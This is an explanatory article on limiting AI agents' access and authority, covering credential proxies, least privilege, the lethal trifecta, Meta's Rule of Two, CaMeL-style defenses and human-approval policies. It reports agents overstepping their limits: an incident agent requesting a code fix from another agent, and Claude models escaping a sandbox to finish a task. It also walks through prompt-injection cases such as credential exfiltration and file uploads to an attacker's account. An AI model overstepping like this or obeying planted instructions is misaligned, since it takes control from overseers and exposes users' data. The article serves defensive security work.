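# How much authority and access to give AI tools: credentials, human review and tasks kept off limits

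## What an AI agent can reach and who sets its limits

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools repeatedly, with little or no human input between steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can edit files, run commands, send email or pay a bill. Someone therefore has to decide in advance what it can reach and which of these actions it may take without asking.

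### One bug fix, turn by turn

Suppose a developer's login code is failing its tests, the small checks that programmers write to catch mistakes. The developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, for a fix. The AI model behind it can only produce text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness, passes it the request and a list of available tools.

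In Anthropic's example session, the model first returns a tool call (a request for one action) to run the tests. The harness runs them on the laptop and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests two files, the login code and its tests, and the harness returns their contents. Next the model requests an edit and another test run, and the three failing tests pass. Its fourth and last output reports the fix and contains no tool call, so the loop stops. A bigger job can take dozens of calls.

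Nothing on the laptop changes until the harness acts on a request, so the harness is a natural place to set limits. The developer can have it refuse certain calls, or pause and ask. If it refuses a call, the model receives the rejection as another result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

Those commands run under the developer's own account. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that its user could. On a working laptop, this gives it access to much more than the login code, including files that hold credentials (secrets such as passwords, tokens and API keys that prove identity to a service). Command-line programs commonly keep credentials on disk so that users don't have to retype them. One file may hold the credentials for the company's cloud account and another those for its servers. By default the agent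 can read both files, though it needs neither to fix the login bug.

A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, restricts an agent less than the name suggests. By default, Claude Code's sandbox let commands write only to the project's directory but read nearly the whole computer, according to Anthropic's October 2025 description. A post on the programming blog Arrange Act Assert warned in August 2026 that credential files stay readable until the user blocks them. Jiangren's course page *Claude Code Sandboxing* points out that commands also inherit any tokens stored in the surrounding session's settings. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and Anthropic lists several helper programs that run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

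Careful storage protects keys only partly. According to Anthropic, Claude Code on Linux keeps its own keys in a file that only the user's account can access. This keeps other people on the machine from reading the keys, but a command that runs as the user still can.

The vendor, the developer and the employer can each limit an agent, but they don't have equal power. The vendor picks the defaults. Recent versions of Claude Code start in a mode where an automatic checker screens most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking. The developer can switch to a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands, or to a planning mode that leaves source files alone. An employer can add its own rules, but users can override some of them. The University of Vermont tells its staff that users cannot undo an administrator's rule denying access. For the sandbox's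 file rules, however, the user's settings merge with the organization's, and a user can restore access to files that the organization meant to block.

### Access without authority, and the reverse

An agent's access is what it is technically able to read, change or contact, while its authority is what it may decide or do without asking. People often grant both together and forget that they differ.

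OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives an example of an agent with access but not authority. A company assigns the agent to process invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. Every technical check passes because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do. An employee would probably have recognized a new commitment and asked. Conventional payment software would have stopped because renewal matched none of its rules.

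An agent can also have authority without access, which is less dangerous but more annoying. Suppose a developer tells the coding agent to submit its fix as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for colleagues to review it, but the laptop's login to the code-hosting service has expired. Problems like this tempt people to give the agent a broader login than the job needs.

### Three ways it goes wrong

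The simplest kind of failure is error, where the agent misreads the request or gets a fact wrong and acts on it. A developer who asks an agent to delete old test data may lose a table that a colleague still needed. No one intended harm, and the agent roughly followed one possible reading of its instructions.

Overstepping is different because the agent understands the task but exceeds its limits to finish it or improve on it. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Jason Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent his team built to help with security incidents. The team gave it read-only access to production logs, access to the workplace chat service Slack, and the ability to draft a report afterwards. In November 2025 the team moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the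 root cause before any human had arrived, which completed its assigned work. It then messaged a second agent that could write code and asked for a fix.

A person reviewed that fix before it went live, and Clinton rightly takes the episode as evidence that the controls worked. But the list of tools understated what the agent could reach, because Slack also gave it access to anyone there who would take a request, including other agents. Clinton similarly concludes that teams should limit access and actions rather than rely on what today's model seems unable to do.

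The remaining route is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. This works because whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input beside the developer's request, so a sentence in a file can steer the next step much as the developer's words do. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent working on a parser bug when text in the repository, the project's store of code, tells it to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Attackers have also used prompt injection in practice. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. Clinton writes that injection succeeds less often as models improve, but still sometimes works.

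Prompt injection is only part of the problem. Clinton's own review procedure rates the agent-specific risk as near zero when an agent reads nothing that an attacker could have written. By his account, the agent in the incident read no such text, but it still overstepped.

### The confused deputy

Computer security named one version of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one of them entered the billing file's name. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there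 and let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler was the deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights used in a way its owners never intended. According to Hardy, it served "two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. It used its own rights for the user's output when it should have used the user's.

An agent with a developer's access is in much the same position. One scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an agent that installs software patches and can write almost anywhere on a company's machines. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting logs that the employee could not have deleted directly.

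Hardy proposed giving the compiler a separate token for each file. Each token identified a file and granted permission to write to it. The compiler would use the user's token to write the user's output, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no token for it to give. This works when programmers can rewrite the deputy, in this case the compiler. A language model receives the developer's request and a sentence planted by a stranger as one stretch of text, so developers can't rely on the model alone to tell them apart.

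### Least privilege and least agency

Error, overstepping and injection have different causes, and a filter that catches planted instructions won't catch an agent's own misreading. In each case, though, the agent can do only what its access allows. The most damage it could do with that access is called its blast radius. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits risk into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could cause. According to the paper, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while each new capability and permission has increased the potential damage. By May 2026, Anthropic's engineers routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

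OpenAI's guide also accounts for the harm that remains after controls are in place, which can be larger than it looks. For example, if an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, requiring a person to approve each message prevents it from sending one unchecked. But the agent has still read the sensitive records, and they may leak through another permitted path.

The standard way to shrink the blast radius is least privilege, one of eight design principles for secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko's slides for a university security course, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the original page, which gives the reasons. The rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces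 the ways powerful programs can interact, so investigators have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder meant least privilege to apply to programs as well as people, and the US standards agency NIST likewise extends its definition to "processes acting on behalf of users". Practice falls well short of this principle. *Least-privilege access* (Rijo, 2026), which traces the idea from 1975 to AI agents, reports Microsoft's finding that under 5 percent of the cloud permissions people grant are ever used.

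The 1975 glossary defines authorizing someone as granting them access. That was a reasonable simplification when programs did only what their programmers had written. An AI agent chooses its own steps, and a list of permissions doesn't determine which steps it takes, how many it takes or who approves them. For example, an email agent needs the same permission to send whether it sends one message a day that someone has read or ten thousand that no one has.

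Least agency is an attempt to close that gap. The term comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit-led community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2025) released its list of the ten most critical risks for agents on December 9, 2025, with contributions from more than 100 experts. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes the principle as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks. A bounded task has a stated goal, fixed limits and an end point that someone can check. According to the compliance company Sprinto's summary of a white paper by Anthropic, least agency adds to least privilege by limiting what each tool can do, how often and where. For the mail agent, that could mean a daily cap, a fixed list of recipients, or a rule that it writes drafts and a person sends them.

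### The May 2026 guidance and four positions

Governments have taken up the same ideas. On May 1, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the document that contains the patching scenario. CISA issued it with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for developers, vendors and operators of agents. Their recommendations are not binding, and they include a disclaimer that the text should not be treated as legal advice.

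They sort the risks into five kinds:

- **Privilege:** an agent holds more access than its job needs, like a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings.
- **Design and configuration:** people set the system up badly, for instance by checking permissions once at start-up and never again.
- **Behavior:** the agent misreads its goal, finds a loophole in it, or follows an attacker.
- **Structure:** agents and tools depend on one another, and a fault in one spreads.
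- **Accountability:** nobody can reconstruct which step or which choice led to the outcome.

Error, overstepping and injection fall mainly under behavior. The other headings mostly concern how people build an agent's surroundings and monitor what it does. An organization has the most direct control over these areas.

The agencies' recommendations draw on four positions that other people hold separately and more firmly. Some think an agent should never hold credentials or dangerous combinations of access, however well it behaves. Others want people to approve any consequential action before it runs. Those who doubt that people can keep up would replace most approvals with automatic checks and widen an agent's authority in stages as evidence of safe work builds up. A fourth group would keep AI out of certain tasks altogether.

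## Keeping credentials and dangerous combinations of access away from the agent

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic ran a phishing test on the company's staff. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup, but one step told the agent to read the file holding Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic tried the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent out the credentials 24 times.

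The instruction came from the user, so safeguards that compare an agent's actions with its user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. The company concludes that only limits in the agent's environment would have stopped it, such as a block on traffic to the outside address or a file rule that denies it access to the credentials.

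The strongest argument for hard limits is that an agent can't leak or misuse anything it can't access, whatever has gone wrong. Training and instructions only change what a model tends to do. The limits have to be sound, however, as Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

Clinton says his team follows the rule that the environment an agent runs in "should never hold a credential worth stealing". A firm boundary also lets people supervise less. By July 2026 an internal agent was writing more than half of the code Anthropic's staff submitted for review. Clinton says the company can run the agent safely mainly because it works in temporary virtual machines with no access to production keys, and a person reviews the code before it is merged.

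### Opening a pull request without the key

Credential isolation is an arrangement in which an agent can use a service without ever holding the credential for it. Suppose the coding agent has fixed the login bug and now has to open a pull request on GitHub, a service that hosts code. GitHub wants a valid token. Docker's *Manage credentials*, the documentation for one company's agent sandboxes, describes how the agent can manage without one:

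1. The developer stores the GitHub token on the laptop, outside the sandbox, usually in the operating system's keychain.
2. The agent starts inside the sandbox. Where its tools would look for the token, they find a placeholder such as "proxy-managed".
3. The agent runs GitHub's command-line program to open the pull request, and the program sends a request carrying the placeholder.
4. The request has to pass through a proxy, a program on the laptop that relays network traffic. The proxy checks whether the destination is on its list, which for GitHub has six domains.
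5. If it is, the proxy overwrites the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
6. GitHub opens the pull request, and the proxy passes the reply back to the agent.

If a planted sentence tells the agent to send its token to some other site, that site receives a useless placeholder.

The agent also has to upload its changes before it can open a pull request, and many developers do this with a private key instead of a token. Docker lets programs in the sandbox have the laptop sign something with the key, but they cannot read or copy the key itself.

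Keys can also leak in a service's reply, for example when an error message repeats the original request. Docker's proxy searches replies for secrets that developers set up themselves and masks any copy it recognizes. Docker warns that this filter can miss a secret, such as one the service has split across separate fields.

OpenAI and Anthropic recommend the same basic arrangement but differ in the details. In OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a "credential broker" does the same job as Docker's proxy, adding narrowly limited credentials to approved requests. One key stays readable inside the sandbox because the software there needs it to connect to OpenAI, but it would be of little use to a thief because it only permits connecting an environment. OpenAI also warns against the common half-measure of keeping a secret in a vault and then copying it into the agent's environment when work starts, because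 code that the agent writes can read it there.

Anthropic explains that encryption makes the proxy harder to build. Most web traffic is encrypted end to end, so an ordinary proxy can't insert a key. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic, add the key and encrypt it again, and the sandbox must first accept the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. Alternatively, the agent can ask a custom tool to push a branch or query a database, and a program outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request. This avoids the decryption, but someone has to supply a tool for each service.

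Many such tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted, Sean Lynch wrote that MCP's real value is keeping logins away from the agent. He suggested that the protocol's ideal form might be "just an auth gateway for the API and nothing else".

### Harmful requests through the proxy

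Isolating the token prevents an attacker who takes over the agent from copying it and using it later from another computer. While the attacker controls the agent, however, the agent can still do whatever the token allows. The proxy checks where a request is going but not whether anyone wanted it, so it adds the real token to a request that deletes a branch just as it does to one that opens a pull request.

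Data can leave by the same route. An outside party told Anthropic about an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork's sandbox allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs it to function. The attacker put a file in the user's working folder, with hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

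The attacker in this case supplied a credential rather than stealing one. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that rejects any key except the one issued for that session. The company now treats each entry on a list of allowed domains as a "capability grant", meaning that the agent gains every function the domain offers. By that standard, Docker's GitHub list grants broad access. It includes the site where GitHub users publish snippets of text, so an agent could post a private file there if its token permits it.

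### Limiting what the agent can still do

The most direct remedy is a token that allows less. A token's scope is the list of things it allows, and for the login fix it could cover one repository and exclude merging. In the parser example from OpenAI, the agent may open a draft pull request but cannot merge it, and the repository's rules block unapproved packages. A hijacked agent can still waste time or propose a bad change, but it can't merge that change.

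Microsoft recommends building roles around the smallest useful piece of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and separating the right to read from the right to write. It also describes how teams lose that separation. They give an agent a broad read-only role because the job seems harmless, then grant it broad write access when they want it to fix the problems it finds. Access can also widen without anyone deciding to widen it, since OpenAI points out that a connector that can only read today may gain a write action in its next version.

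Read-only access is a good default because it rules out many kinds of accident. Clinton suggests that a company worried about losing its production database should remove the delete action from the agent's tools. He admits that this works less well for agents with a browser or a command line, since either gives the agent another way to delete the database. Read access also carries risks, because a folder of source code often contains credentials that someone left there. Anthropic suggests copying over only the files the agent needs.

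Expiring tokens limit how long a mistake or theft can do damage. Microsoft's approach is to give the agent minimal access by default, raise it for one piece of work and lower it automatically afterwards. Microsoft says that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. Even when a token has an expiry date, stopping the agent may not be enough. OpenAI warns that a token another service already holds can stay valid after the task is ended, so responders need to revoke it separately.

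If an agent uses a developer's token, GitHub's records attribute everything it does to the developer, and cutting off the agent also cuts off the developer. Microsoft wants each agent to have its own identity with a named human owner. When several agents share one secret, it is slow to shut one down and hard to tell which one acted. Clinton accepts either a dedicated account that does one job or a person's own login with that person at the keyboard. He is wary of the cases in between, where an agent uses someone's authority in systems that the person isn't watching.

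Files and network connections need separate limits, because a token's scope doesn't restrict what an agent can reach on the rest of the laptop. Cowork originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. It could reach only the folders that the user had chosen, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Anthropic offers three settings for those folders: read-only, read and write, and one that lets the agent write but not delete. A developer can also block all of the sandbox's network connections except the one to the proxy.

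These boundaries have weak points. Anthropic's lightest sandbox checks the site name a program provides but doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic, so code inside the sandbox could reach a site that isn't on the allowed list. Strong isolation also keeps out a company's own security software, and business customers asked Anthropic why their monitoring tools couldn't see inside Cowork. More broadly, Anthropic found that mature, widely used components held up while the parts it wrote itself broke. This is a reason for caution about building a credential proxy in-house, because the proxy can use every key.

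### Impossible or only tedious

Anthropic's guide for companies, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), proposes judging each security control by whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Zero trust means trusting nothing by default and assuming an attacker has already got in. Limits on the number of attempts, or login codes sent by text message, mostly just slow an attacker down, and an attacker who uses AI to automate the attempts can keep trying with almost no effort. The guide therefore ranks controls that remove a capability above ones that slow its use. Its examples of controls that pass the test include expiring tokens, credentials tied to a piece of hardware, and network paths that do not exist.

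In June, Dick Hardt (2026) accepted Anthropic's test in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, but argued that expiring tokens fail it. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A shorter life reduces the time a thief can use one, but there is still a token to steal. Hardt proposed that the agent instead prove its identity by signing each request with a private key that never leaves its machine, so that a thief who broke in would find no reusable token.

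Hardt has a stake in this, because he is the founder and chief executive of Hellō and his draft standard, *Agent Auth Protocol*, does exactly what the essay recommends. But he is right that a short expiry doesn't prevent theft, and ten minutes is plenty of time for an automated attacker. Isolation helps somewhat, because a token that stays with the proxy can't be stolen from the agent's sandbox. The token is still exposed on the laptop and at the service that receives it, and signing would help in both places.

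Signing would not stop a hijacked agent from signing a harmful request. Hardt's second objection, which he considers the larger one, addresses this problem. Companies usually give an agent permission to use a tool, such as the payments system, and then check each call for malformed details. He thinks the details should be part of the permission. His example is an agent that may move at most $3,000, to one named payee, once, before Friday. For the login fix, the equivalent permission would be to open one pull request, from one branch, in one repository. With such limits, it matters much less whether the agent has misread something or an attacker has taken it over. But a person or program has to work out the right limits for every task before it starts.

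### The lethal trifecta

Even if the developer has done all this and the token allows little beyond reading the company's repositories and opening pull requests, the agent may still leak private code, because it can send text elsewhere through a pull request.

Researchers demonstrated this against GitHub's own MCP tool in 2025. The tool could read both private repositories and public issues, the bug reports that anyone may file. Each permission was reasonable on its own, but together they let an attacker file an issue with hidden instructions and have the agent copy private material into a public pull request.

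Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, used the case to illustrate a general rule that an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts products that promise to filter out malicious text. Vendors advertise that these products catch 95 percent of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security, since an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through.

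He also worries that users can assemble the trifecta themselves. A vendor can close a security hole in its own product, but when users connect one company's email tool to another company's web tool, no vendor has reviewed the combination. Microsoft makes a similar point about companies, where access to email, files, tickets and code may look low-risk when each system is considered separately, but access to all four allows things that nobody approved.

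### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta concerns stolen data. An agent that an attacker has tricked into deleting files has leaked nothing, yet it has done harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to cover this. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
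- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta borrowed the form of this rule from the developers of Chromium, the software underneath Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates their rule to 2019. Under it, programmers should combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

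Meta describes an imaginary Email-Bot that summarizes a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message tells it to gather private emails and forward them to the attacker. The attack works because the bot has all three properties. Removing any one of them stops the attack, though the resulting products are very different.

Without A, the bot reads only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. A first message from a new customer doesn't reach it either, and mail from a friend's hijacked account would still get through.

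Without B, the bot can read and send anything, but it works in a test environment with no real inbox, so an injection can't do any significant harm. This version is fine for development but can't serve as an email assistant.

Without C, the bot reads all the mail and drafts replies, but it can send them only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Most people would probably choose this option because it keeps nearly all of the bot's usefulness. However, it relies on a person who may be tired to check the drafts, and Meta itself lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning as a way the design can fail.

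Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule, especially because it covered changing state, which his own rule had left out. Meta's original diagram, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labelled every overlap between two circles "Safe". Willison soon objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data.

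One of the rule's authors agreed that the label was wrong, and Meta changed it to "lower risk". He described the rule as a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, not as sufficient security. He also explained that B covers any system that matters, whether or not it holds private data. On that reading, an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. This answers much of Willison's objection, but the difficulty is now in deciding which systems matter.

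The rule also has nothing to offer against mistakes and overstepping, as Meta acknowledges. Clinton's incident-response agent satisfied it and still overstepped.

An agent can switch which two properties it has during a job. Duffield (2026), in *Escaping the Trifecta*, considers an agent that fixes bugs in a live product. It needs production data to find the cause and web searches to understand error messages, and having both completes the trifecta. He splits the work into two phases. The agent first searches the web freely, with no access to production data. As soon as it queries that data, it loses the ability to search. If it later needs another search, a person has to review what it has gathered and approve the return to the first phase.

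The weakness is that anything planted during the first phase stays in the agent's memory for the second. The agent can no longer reach the web by then, but it can still write code, so the final pull request has to go somewhere private and somebody has to read it. The original bug report may also contain customer data, and Duffield relies on the person who escalates it to remove that data first.

### The cost in finished tasks

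Moving a key to a proxy takes setup work, but the agent can still do everything the token allows. Separating what an agent reads from what it does restricts it more, because useful work often depends on what the agent finds. In the login fix, for example, the model had to read the failing tests before it could choose which files to open. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that most defenses can't support tasks like this.

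Researchers have measured the drawbacks most closely for CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It splits the agent into two models. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarize them and sends the result. The second model has no tools. An instruction planted in the notes can distort the summary but cannot add a step to the program.

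A distorted summary could still do damage, so CaMeL also tracks the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that every value carries a label recording where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy, which might forbid emailing private notes to anyone outside the company.

The first tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the loss of usefulness in those tests as comparatively modest. A measurement from November 2026 looks far worse. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran 15 freely downloadable models on AgentDojo, 13 of them small enough to suit local use. These are the averages for CaMeL, for the same models without a defense, and for CapLite, the authors' own alternative:

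| | No defense | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 59.4% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Successful attacks, of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 | 0 |
| Tokens (units of text) per task | 28,000 | 93,700 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but agents using it completed fewer than half as many tasks. Much of that loss reflects the models' limitations, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program at the start. One small model failed to do so in 68 percent of runs. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9 percent for the smallest model to 3.3 percent for the largest. In October, Peters-Gill and colleagues found across five models that the loss from their version shrank as models improved and was modest for the strongest. Their version reduced successful attacks from 12.9 percent with no protection to zero.

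Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies that check where data may go and tested only whether an attacker could change the agent's steps, so their results don't show that better models have solved the problem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports results for CaMeL with those policies on and off. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With them off, it was more useful, but 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. Randori, another design in the same comparison, came close to perfect security with no loss of usefulness, so the trade-off may not be permanent.

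The division between two models could also fail when the policies were off. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes two trials in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file specified, and the attacker's instructions got past the defense.

CapLite does not need a model that programs well. Its fixed rules, which no model writes, allow a payment or message only if the user's request itself names the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines whom or what the action affects. This is close to the permission for each call that Hardt wants, with the limits taken from the request. Because the rules are rigid, CapLite has to stop and ask if a user tells the agent to reply to "whoever sent the invoice". Xu and colleagues counted each of those stops as a failure.

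Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because the plan has to allow for whatever may appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL increased the models' output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 on the same test. The total cost was only $5.40, so the delay may matter more than the money.

OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push employees toward tools their employer doesn't govern, where none of these limits apply. When a legitimate task needs more access than the agent has, OpenAI advises pausing the task and requesting approval.

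## Having a person approve the actions that matter

Even an agent with narrow access can do something its user didn't want, because permissions cover tools, files and recipients but not purposes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. It has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Only someone who remembers the original instruction and knows what went into the file can tell that it shouldn't be sent.

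People who favor human approval also point out that some mistakes are permanent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should decide how far to automate an action and ranks reversibility first, because it "converts an error into a cost". If the agent spoils a spreadsheet, someone can restore yesterday's version in ten minutes, but a confidential file sent to the wrong company can't be taken back, so a check is useful only before the agent sends it.

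Finally, a person has to answer for the result, because an agent can't pay damages or lose its job. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, holds that the organizations deploying agents and the people overseeing them remain accountable for what the agents do. Requiring approval identifies who is responsible before the agent acts, while that person can still refuse.

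Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that people often grant too much permission when prompts overwhelm them. An approval system must therefore limit its requests to the actions that matter.

### Who decides when the agent asks

According to the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, the designers or operators of a system should decide when it needs human approval, and should not leave this to the agent. The agencies add several rules:

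- The agent must not carry out a high-impact action until a person has approved it. Examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.
- The organization should class the agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match.
- Any request to delete logs or audit records should go into quarantine until a person has reviewed and approved it.
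- The organization should assign responsibility for errors clearly.

Logs have their own rule because investigators need them to reconstruct everything else. In the agencies' patching scenario, the rule would have held the employee's request to clean up the firewall logs for review, and the reviewer could have asked why someone outside the privileged IT group wanted them deleted.

Experimental evidence also supports keeping the decision away from the agent. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on short office and coding scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash is a reasonable reading of that request, but permanently deleting it may call for a question first. The models first judged a proposed action, then received the same scenario as a task, with tools and a way to ask the user. All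 ten chose to ask less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 percent of its judgments but only 4.2 percent of its tasks.

The two settings differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't explain the drop, but it shows that a model's good judgment about when to ask may not carry over to its behavior. People don't share a standard for models to learn, either. The three computer science students who labeled the 156 scenarios all agreed on only 79. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they chose correctly at least 97 percent of the time. It is therefore better to write the rules down, and preferably to have software outside the model enforce them.

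*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple order of checks for such software. The software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list. It holds everything else for a person to review, including actions nobody anticipated.

Some rules accidentally let the agent decide whether to ask a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking if the action is irreversible, if it exceeds a spending limit, or if the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold. Ordinary software can check the first two conditions, but if the agent estimates its own chance of success, an overconfident agent won't ask when it should.

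### Sorting an office agent's actions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer a scale for reversibility with a default policy for each class:

- R0 actions change nothing, and the agent may simply take them.
- R1 actions are fully restorable, and the agent may take them and then notify someone.
- R2 actions leave something that a further step can put right at a limited, known cost. The agent should ask or stay within a budget approved in advance.
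- R3 actions are hard to recover from because recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. The agent should ask every time.
- R4 actions are irreversible, and the agent should never take them on its own.

The table applies this scale and the agencies' other two tests to an office agent at a small company. "Logged" means the action goes on a list that someone checks each day. Actions that run freely still leave a technical record.

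| Action | Harm if wrong | Chance of error | Undoing it | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the user's calendar | Low | Low | Nothing to undo (R0) | Runs freely |
| Save a draft reply | Low | Medium | Delete the draft (R1) | Runs freely |
| Move a team meeting | Low | Low | Move it back (R1) | Runs, logged |
| Edit the budget spreadsheet | Medium | Medium | Restore the saved version (R1) | Runs, logged |
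| Book a refundable hotel room | Medium | Medium | Cancel for a known fee (R2) | Runs and logged under $300, otherwise waits |
| Share a client folder with a colleague | High | Low | Withdraw access, though the colleague may have copied files (R3) | Waits |
| Email a customer | High | Medium | No way to recall it (R4) | Waits |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | High | High | Ask for the money back (R3 at best) | Waits |

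Another company could reasonably rate some of these differently. The invoice is rated highest for chance of error because it comes from outside and may be fake or contain planted instructions. IMDA lists exposure to outside systems, complex tasks and freedom to choose the steps among the things that make failure more likely. Moving a meeting also sends notices to everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi ignore these notices and classify the change by whether the meeting can be moved back to its old time, but a company might want to be stricter when a customer is invited.

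The spreadsheet's place in the table assumes that changes to it can be safely undone, which is often not true. Waghmare and Sufi tested undoing an agent's edit after someone else had edited the same file. Restoring the whole earlier version removed the agent's mistake but also erased the later work in all eight trials. They conclude that having an undo command is not enough to let an agent act alone. Someone must have saved the earlier state, have the authority to restore it and know that the method works. The method must also protect later work, and the action must not have had irreversible effects elsewhere.

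Reading a calendar is harmless only while the agent has no way to pass on what it reads. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the software treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs from two sets of simulated tasks and found 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action. Their rule would have required a person's approval for all 29, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have caught 18. Their rule caught the other 11 because it treats web requests as a possible leak.

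The rule added only nine questions to the simpler rule's total across 1,209 ordinary runs, but with either rule the agent would have stopped to ask about 1.6 times per run on average. Of the 770 ordinary tasks it had originally completed, it would have finished only 119 without asking a question.

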